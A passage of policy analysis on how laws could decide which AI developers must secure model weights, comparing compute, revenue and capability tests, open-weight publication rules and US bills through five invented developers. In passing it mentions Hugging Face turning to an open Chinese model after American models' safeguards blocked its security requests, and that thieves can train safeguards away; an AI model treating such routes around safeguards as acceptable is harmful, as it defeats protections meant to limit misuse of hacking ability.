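### Publishing to avoid the duty

If a developer's duty to secure a model ends at publication, the developer can avoid the duty by publishing the weights. At the invented price, SL4 would cost C more each year than its entire annual revenue. C could find a buyer or delete the model, but it could also put the weights on a public website at almost no cost. Any criminal group could then download the hacking model that the legislature wanted to keep from such groups.

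A, the large AI company, would be much less tempted to publish its best model, because it would lose far more by giving the model away than it would save on security. But A might publish an older model, which would exempt all weaker closed models, both its own and its competitors'.

A separate rule on the decision to publish would close this loophole. Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code is such a rule, though it also covers other kinds of release. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they aren't, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

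The Code requires developers to consider how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards, and to choose safeguards that suit the way the model will reach its users. Its examples of safety measures include keeping the weights private at first. Withdrawing an open model is useless once people have copied its weights, so only the assessment before publication can prevent harm.

Measure 4.2 lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET notes that developers have to define their limits in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release. But if C had set a high limit from the start, it could still publish its model and escape the security duty. In a mandate where this limit determines whether a developer must meet SL4, a regulator should set it.

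The regulator could reuse the comparison from the exemption. If an equally good model is already public, publishing another adds little danger, just as stealing another adds little. But the comparison needs a fixed reference point. If each release is allowed to be 5% better at hacking than the last, the tenth could be 63% better than the original model, even though no single step looked important.

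### The dispute over a rule on publishing

Supporters of open models have a strong argument that these models help defend against cyberattacks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Zhipu claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

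Open models also have benefits beyond security. AISI points out that users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and keep using them without a provider changing or discontinuing them. Some safety research needs access to the weights. Some reasons for publishing more American models are political. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A strict rule on publication would work against that aim, and Chinese developers would probably ignore it.

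The case for a rule is that publishing a model's weights is permanent, and attackers can use a model faster than many defenders can respond. Papadatos, whom The Next Web quotes against Delangue, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Defenders can also fall behind because software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In an October test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

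Some attackers already use open models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Many of the people in this dispute have a commercial interest in its outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while Hugging Face depends on people sharing open ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Zhipu's announcement by warning about open models that are near the state of the art at hacking. Brockman's warning and Delangue's optimism both suit their companies, so the test results deserve more weight than either.

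A short delay before publication seems easier to justify than a ban, at least when the risk is hacking. Zhipu announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Two weeks is too short for most organisations to fix their systems, and the safeguards turned out to be weak. A delay of a few months, with early access for the companies that maintain important software, would preserve most of the defensive benefit.

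Delaying publication protects less against biological weapons, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than software fixes. If tests show that a model would give real help to someone making a pathogen, and no public model offers the same help, a ban on publishing it is much easier to defend. The ban would be less valuable because it wouldn't affect developers abroad, but it could still delay attackers' access. If an American developer would otherwise release such a model a year before a Chinese one, the ban would deny attackers that extra year.

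### Developer D before publication

D used more compute to train its model than most open models took, so the model may well be better than anything a thief could download. In that case, D would not qualify for the exemption until it published the model's weights.

The danger from theft depends on how long D waits before publishing the weights. If it tests the model for eight weeks, a thief who takes the weights on the first day gets them eight weeks early. An intelligence service would gain something from that, but $1 billion is a lot to pay to prevent it. SL3 seems more reasonable for this period, since it covers criminals and insiders and would also make tampering harder. D should add strict controls on changes to the weights and the training data, because a flaw planted during those eight weeks would reach everyone who downloaded the model.

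A lower security level for models awaiting publication needs a time limit. Otherwise, any developer could qualify for it by claiming that it planned to publish some day. The law could treat a model as closed if its weights were still private after 90 days.

The hardest case is if the tests show that D's model is too dangerous to publish. D would then hold a closed model that needs SL4, with only SL3 in place and no time to upgrade. It could delete the weights or move them to a site that already meets SL4, such as one of the small pilot facilities that Nevo suggests or a site run by a larger company. The law should require D to arrange one of these options before training starts, when D can still negotiate a price for storage and there are no weights to steal.

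## Combining the tests and revising them over time

A compute threshold gives early notice of a large model but misses company C, a small developer whose model is strong at cyberattack. A capability test can identify C's model, but only once its weights exist. A law can use several tests at once, and how it combines them matters as much as where it sets each threshold.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

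A law that joins two tests with "and" covers only the developers that meet both, while a law that joins them with "or" covers those that meet either. For example, a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, joined with "and", cover the large AI company A and the open-weight developer D. Joining them with "or" adds the start-up B, which the law should cover, but also the retailer E, which it should not.

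Invented error rates can illustrate the size of the trade-off. Suppose 20 developers have models that would be dangerous if stolen, and 1,000 have harmless ones. A compute test misses 20% of the dangerous developers and wrongly covers 10% of the harmless ones. A capability test misses 30% and wrongly covers 5%. If the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, requiring developers to meet both tests misses 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of the dangerous developers, while requiring either one misses 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

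| | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous developers missed, out of 20 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless developers covered, out of 1,000 | 5 | 145 |

Suppose the law requires developers to reach SL4, and that this costs each one $1 billion, a figure invented for illustration. Harmless developers would then waste a total of $5 billion if the law joins the tests with "and", or $145 billion if it joins them with "or". A law that uses "or" therefore needs a way to release harmless developers from the duty before they start building SL4 security.

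Joining tests with "or" adds much less coverage when the tests measure similar things. C is small by every measure, so no combination of compute, revenue and AI spending tests would cover it at the thresholds now in use. Compute and capability differ more, so a test of one is more likely to catch what a test of the other misses.

### The definition in the 2024 Act

Five senators, led by Mitt Romney, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) in December of that year. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct, but its definition is a useful example because it contains both kinds of joint. A model had to meet three conditions:

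- its training took more than 10^26 operations
- it was either broadly capable and general-purpose, or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities
- users in the United States could access it

Despite the "or" in the middle, the law doesn't cover specialised models like C's, which took 4×10^24 operations and so fails the compute condition regardless of its purpose. The list of dangerous fields adds only specialised models above 10^26 operations. The hypothetical biological model described earlier took less than 1/800 of that, so the list would not add it.

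If the Act had used "or" instead of "and" after the compute condition, it would have covered far too many models, including every general-purpose chatbot, however small, and a chemistry tutor for schools. A model's purpose is a poor guide to how much harm it could do, so an "or" condition should depend on a measured ability.

B hasn't released its model, so nobody outside B can use it. Because of the condition about users, the Act would probably not have covered B until release. The period before release is a bad time for a security law to have a gap. The Act defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run, which suggests that the senators wanted the duties to begin earlier. But a model still in training has no users, unless B's own staff count.

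The Act would have required developers to protect model weights under standards developed or chosen by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, working with the National Security Agency and others. Developers that failed to implement the standards would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. This is a stronger duty than publishing a framework and following it. But the Act didn't specify a security level or set a deadline for CISA's standards, although it gave the Commerce Department one year to write most of the other rules.

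### Evaluating first and securing second

The Act also required anyone who wanted to release a covered model to put it through a government-designed evaluation. An Under Secretary of Commerce could then ban the release. Every covered developer had to meet the same cybersecurity standards, even if the evaluation showed that its model was weak.

A two-stage security law would make more use of the results. Compute would determine which developers the government evaluates, and the evaluation would determine which of them must reach SL4. American anti-terrorism rules for the chemical industry are a partial precedent. According to Mitch and colleagues, the rules applied only to sites with certain quantities of high-risk chemicals. If the government then classed a site as high-risk, its owner had to write a security plan to meet 18 performance standards, and officials reviewed the plan.

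To see what evaluation adds, suppose 60 developers have each trained a model above the compute threshold and 12 of those models are dangerous. Another 940 developers are below the threshold, and three of them have dangerous models. A full evaluation costs $1 million and a light screening test costs $100,000. Both always give the right answer.

| Rule | Dangerous developers covered, out of 15 | Total cost |
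|---|---|---|
| SL4 for everyone above the threshold | 12 | $60 billion |
| Evaluate everyone above the threshold; SL4 for the dangerous | 12 | $12.1 billion |
| The same, plus screening for everyone below the threshold | 15 | $15.2 billion |

Adding evaluations cuts the cost by four-fifths but doesn't find any additional dangerous developers, because the two-stage design covers only developers that are above the compute threshold and also have a dangerous model. The threshold captures 80% of dangerous developers, so if evaluations caught only 90% of the dangerous models they examined, the law would cover 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of dangerous developers. Even perfect evaluations couldn't raise that share above 80%.

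A low first threshold misses fewer dangerous models. It can be much lower than a threshold for SL4, because a developer whose models prove harmless pays only for an evaluation, not for a secure building. With a first threshold of 10^24 operations, the government would evaluate both C and E, then require extra protection only from C. It would still miss a dangerous biological model trained with 10^23 operations.

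Random checks below the threshold are a weak way to find one dangerous model. If a regulator tested a tenth of the small developers each year, it would have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9^3) of testing C within three years. That may still be enough to make most companies follow a rule.

A two-stage security law couldn't use the 2024 Act's evaluation unchanged. The Act's scoring was meant to show whether a model had sufficient safeguards against dangerous outputs, but a thief can train safeguards away. The Act also compared each model with a "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do without access to any covered model. An exemption for closed models that are no better than open ones would rely on a similar comparison. But the Act's baseline excluded published models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which a thief could also download.

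The larger problem is that a two-stage law gives up the early warning that makes compute attractive as a test. One solution is to set two compute thresholds. Developers above the lower threshold would have their models evaluated and, while waiting for the results, take precautions that can be put in place within days or weeks, such as encrypting every copy of the weights and restricting staff access. Above the higher threshold, where an evaluation is less likely to find the model harmless, the law would presume that the model is dangerous and require SL4 from the start of training.

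### RAND's SAFE-AI tiers

The SAFE-AI plan, Mitch and colleagues' illustration of a government-enforced mandate, has several levels of protection but assigns them by compute alone.

| Training compute | Security duties | How the government checks | Invented developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | Baseline standards, plus a plan to defend against nation-states | Regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting | A, B, D |
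| 10^23 to 10^26 | A plan to meet the baseline standards | Yearly audits | C, E |
| Below 10^23 | Register models and meet the baseline standards | The developer certifies itself | None |

CAISI would be renamed and become a regulator. The President would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate approval, and the board would set the compute thresholds. Developers would report how much compute they use in training runs through a secure website.

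The baseline standards would specify particular measures and could roughly match SL3. The harder standards for the top tier would specify results, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from stealing or altering weights, and let each developer choose its methods. Mitch and colleagues place these harder standards at about SL3 to SL4, but SL4 is meant to stop only the routine operations of a leading intelligence service. If such a service made A its top priority and stole or altered its weights, A would have failed to meet the standard even if it had done everything SL4 requires.

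All developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer that failed an audit would first get a list of corrections, with perhaps 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 to fix moderate ones. Those deadlines are long enough for changes to software and procedures but too short for construction. If the developer still didn't comply, fines would start at $100,000 for problems such as missing documents and at $10 million, plus daily fines, for systemic failures.

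The plan suggests capping total fines at a share of yearly revenue, for example 2%, to avoid ruining small companies, but this would undermine the fines. A's cap would be $400 million, well under the hypothetical $1 billion fine for SL4. B has no revenue, so its cap would be zero, while the retailer E could owe up to $1 billion. The regulator would have to rely on its other main power, suspending a developer's training or releases after repeated or severe violations.

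**The middle tier** covers models whose final training run could cost anything from $70,000 to $70 million at the 2024 prices used earlier. C and E both belong to it and have the same duties. SL3 is more than E's customer-service model needs. It may be about right for C, since SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups, but it would be too little if a foreign intelligence service wanted the model. Even so, C's model would be better protected than under the EU's threshold or the FRONTIER Act's, neither of which covers C.

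The lowest tier has no minimum amount of compute. A student might train a language model with 10 million parameters on a billion tokens, which takes 6×10^16 operations, or about two minutes on one H100 chip at half its peak speed. Read literally, the tier would require the student to register the model and protect it against organised crime. The plan is for "high-risk general-purpose" models, so the Commerce Department could probably exclude the student, but an explicit minimum would be clearer.

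Auditing every developer above 10^23 operations would also require a large staff. Mitch and colleagues report that the office enforcing American health-privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and incidents rose, and at one point had just 60. Self-certification is cheaper but has a poor record. The Defense Department once let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit of a sample found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. This matters little for the lowest tier if the models are harmless, but a developer with a dangerous small model could also certify itself.

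The plan has no rule for open-weight models. D has a model at 2×10^26 operations, so it would have to defend the weights against foreign governments before publishing them, and the plan doesn't end that duty once anyone can download them. An exemption would be easy to add, but separating C from E would be harder because it would require a capability test that could move a developer up or down a tier.

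### Who can change the thresholds

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, so a law needs a way to change it. American lawmakers have been reluctant to let officials do so alone.

| Law or proposal | Who can change the coverage rule | Which changes |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | An Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | Higher thresholds only |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | The Secretary of Energy proposes; Congress must approve | Any new definition |
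| 2024 Act | The Secretary of Commerce recommends; Congress must amend the law | Any change based on dangerous capabilities |
| California's SB 53 | A state department recommends; the Legislature must amend the law | Any new definition |
| SAFE-AI | The regulator's board | Any change to the compute thresholds |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending. The goal is to cover only developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary must also consider progress in algorithms. Such progress lets developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill only allows increases. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out the same restriction and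 predicts that the office in charge would be unprepared and underpowered.

The Under Secretary can therefore release firms from the law but can't extend it to a capable model trained with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1×10^25 in two years. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold to 10^27 as the number of large models grows, but Congress would have to pass a new law to cover the model trained with 1.1×10^25 operations.

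There is a fair argument for letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it. A company below the threshold can plan without worrying that an official will suddenly impose a billion-dollar duty on it, and the decision to regulate more companies arguably belongs to elected legislators. The argument is strongest for SL4 and weakest for light duties such as registration or an evaluation. It also depends on legislators acting before a theft.

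The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department evaluate every AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, though it contains no security standard. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the systems covered, possibly based on capabilities instead of compute, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution that became law. That is nearly as hard as passing a new bill, although Congress would already have finished wording to vote on.

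An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), legislators removed that power as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

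A compromise would let a regulator lower the threshold for registration and evaluation on its own, since a mistake there would do little harm. The regulator could also lower the threshold for SL4, but Congress would have several months to vote the change down before it took effect. If Congress did nothing, the new definition would apply, whereas under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill the old one would stay.

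### Automatic review

Officials with the power to revise a rule may never do so. Mitch and colleagues cite an independent review which found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for the chemical-plant programme in more than a decade. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, and the government could no longer enforce the rules. Expiry dates are a common way to force a legislature to reconsider a law, and the Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date would be risky for a security mandate, because the model weights would still be worth stealing after the duty to protect them lapsed.

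The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years, and the Under Secretary must publish the conclusion and the reasons, which makes neglect easier to notice. But the review only has to consider whether an increase is warranted, and two years is a long time in AI. If the compute needed for an ability falls twentyfold a year, it falls 400-fold in two years.

A law could instead contain a formula that applies unless the regulator gives reasons to depart from it. For example, the threshold for evaluation could start at 10^26 operations and fall threefold a year. After two years it would be about 1.1×10^25, which would cover E. After three years it would be 3.7×10^24, just low enough to cover C. The same formula would be a mistake for an SL4 threshold, because E would have to start building a secure site in the second year.

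Some events should prompt an unscheduled review. If a developer below the evaluation threshold turns out to have a dangerous model, the regulator should check whether others could train one with similar compute. If somebody publishes a much better open model, the regulator should check which closed models still need protection. These reviews are most useful when the regulator can move the two compute thresholds separately, perhaps lowering the one for evaluation while raising the one for SL4.

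### Lead time

Firms need notice mainly when their duties grow. The FRONTIER Act delays any change to its thresholds until at least 180 days after the final rule, but it permits only increases, so the delay mostly postpones relief for firms. A developer entering the large tier has 90 days to publish its framework, which is enough time to write a document but not to build an SL4 site.

A planning threshold below the SL4 threshold would give more warning. If a developer's largest run grows *g*-fold a year and an SL4 site takes *t* years to build, the developer should begin planning when its runs reach

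*T* / *g*^*t*

where *T* is the SL4 threshold. With fourfold growth, two years of construction and an SL4 threshold of 10^26, planning would start at about 6×10^24. The developer would have to tell the regulator about its next training runs and show where it could house the weights. It would not have to build anything until it had firm plans for a run above 10^26. E would have to file a plan too, but it could truthfully write that it doesn't expect to train a larger model.

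The formula doesn't work for a developer whose first large run is already above the SL4 threshold, as B's might be. Hardware can give some warning in such cases. The 2024 Act required owners to report the location of any data centre with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. At half that speed, such a site performs 10^26 operations in 23 days.

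That requirement would miss smaller sites that run for longer. The 30,000 H100 chips in the earlier example have a combined peak of about 3×10^19 operations per second, well below the reporting level, yet they could reach 10^26 operations in 78 days at half speed. The site's owner also files the report, so a start-up that rents its chips would not appear in it. A better rule for a security law would have developers give notice when they sign a contract for enough computing to cross the threshold.

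Some developers will still become covered by the law before they have a secure site. They could rent space in one that already meets SL4, or delay training until their own is ready. Letting them train first and secure the site later would leave the weights exposed for about two years, which is longer than most models stay ahead of open models.

### Leaving coverage

A developer should be able to leave a costly regime when it no longer has anything dangerous to protect, but some developers could leave for reasons that have little to do with their weights. If the Under Secretary raised the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold to 10^27, B and D would lose their future duties under the Act once the change took effect, even though their weights would be just as dangerous as before. The Act's spending test can release a developer in the same way when an old training run drops out of the 36-month window.

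It makes more sense to end the duty separately for each model. It could end when the developer has deleted every private copy or published the weights, when tests show that the model is harmless, or when an open model is at least as capable in every dangerous field. The developer would have to supply the evidence, and the duty would continue until the regulator agreed.

A slow regulator could then keep a harmless developer in coverage for years. The 2024 Act had a procedure for a similar problem. If the Under Secretary banned a model's release, the developer was entitled to an explanation and could request a second review, which took priority over others and had a 90-day limit. The developer could then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also had 90 days. A security mandate could use the same steps and time limits for developers that want to leave coverage.

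Frequent changes of status would also be expensive. Suppose a developer's best model becomes exempt in March because of a new open model, and the developer finishes training a better one in June. If it dismissed its guards and reconnected its isolated network in March, it would have to undo both changes in June. The law could avoid this by reducing the duty from SL4 to SL3 at first and ending it after a year without another dangerous model. Developers with no plans for a stronger model could ask to be released from the duty sooner.

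### Five developers under four designs

The table compares four ways to assign a duty to protect weights. The first two require SL4 of every developer they cover. The revenue condition is $500 million a year, and the compute threshold is 10^26 operations throughout.

The fourth design requires SL4 above that threshold and an evaluation of every model above 10^24. If the evaluation finds a model dangerous, its developer must reach SL3 or SL4, depending on who would want to steal the model. The design exempts closed models that are no better than an open one in any dangerous field, and it requires only SL3 for a short period before publication.

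| Developer | Compute alone | Compute and revenue | RAND's tiers | Compute or capability, with an open-weight exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large AI company | SL4 | SL4 | Top tier | SL4 |
| B, a start-up with no revenue | SL4 | **Missed** | Top tier | SL4 |
| C, small but strong at cyberattack | **Missed** | **Missed** | Middle tier, **perhaps too low** | SL3 or SL4, once tested |
| D, an open-weight developer | SL4, **too high** | SL4, **too high** | Top tier, **too high** | SL3 until publication |
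| E, a retailer with a harmless model | Not covered | Not covered | Middle tier, **too high** | Not covered |

Compute alone misses C, whose distilled model needed little compute, and makes D pay for SL4 to protect weights that will soon be public.

Adding a revenue test with "and" creates a new error and fixes none. The law no longer covers B, which has no sales. C now fails both tests, so lowering only one threshold would not bring it in.

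RAND's tiers leave no one out, which is their main strength. But they get some levels of protection wrong, because the middle tier treats C and E alike and the plan has no rule for publication.

On paper, the fourth design gives each of the five developers a suitable duty. It would also work if E trained a customer-service model with 2×10^26 operations. The compute test would cover E, but the exemption would release it because thieves could download better models for anything dangerous. E would still need the exemption decision before training began, based on a forecast of the model's abilities. Otherwise, it would have to start training at an SL4 site that it would never need.

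C is the weak point even in the fourth design, because its duty starts only after a test and it probably can't afford SL4. This design also depends far more than the others on good evaluations. If the tests failed to reveal C's hacking ability, the result for C would be the same as under a rule based on compute alone. The five companies were chosen to expose the faults of simpler rules, so the number of errors in each column doesn't predict how often a design would fail in practice.
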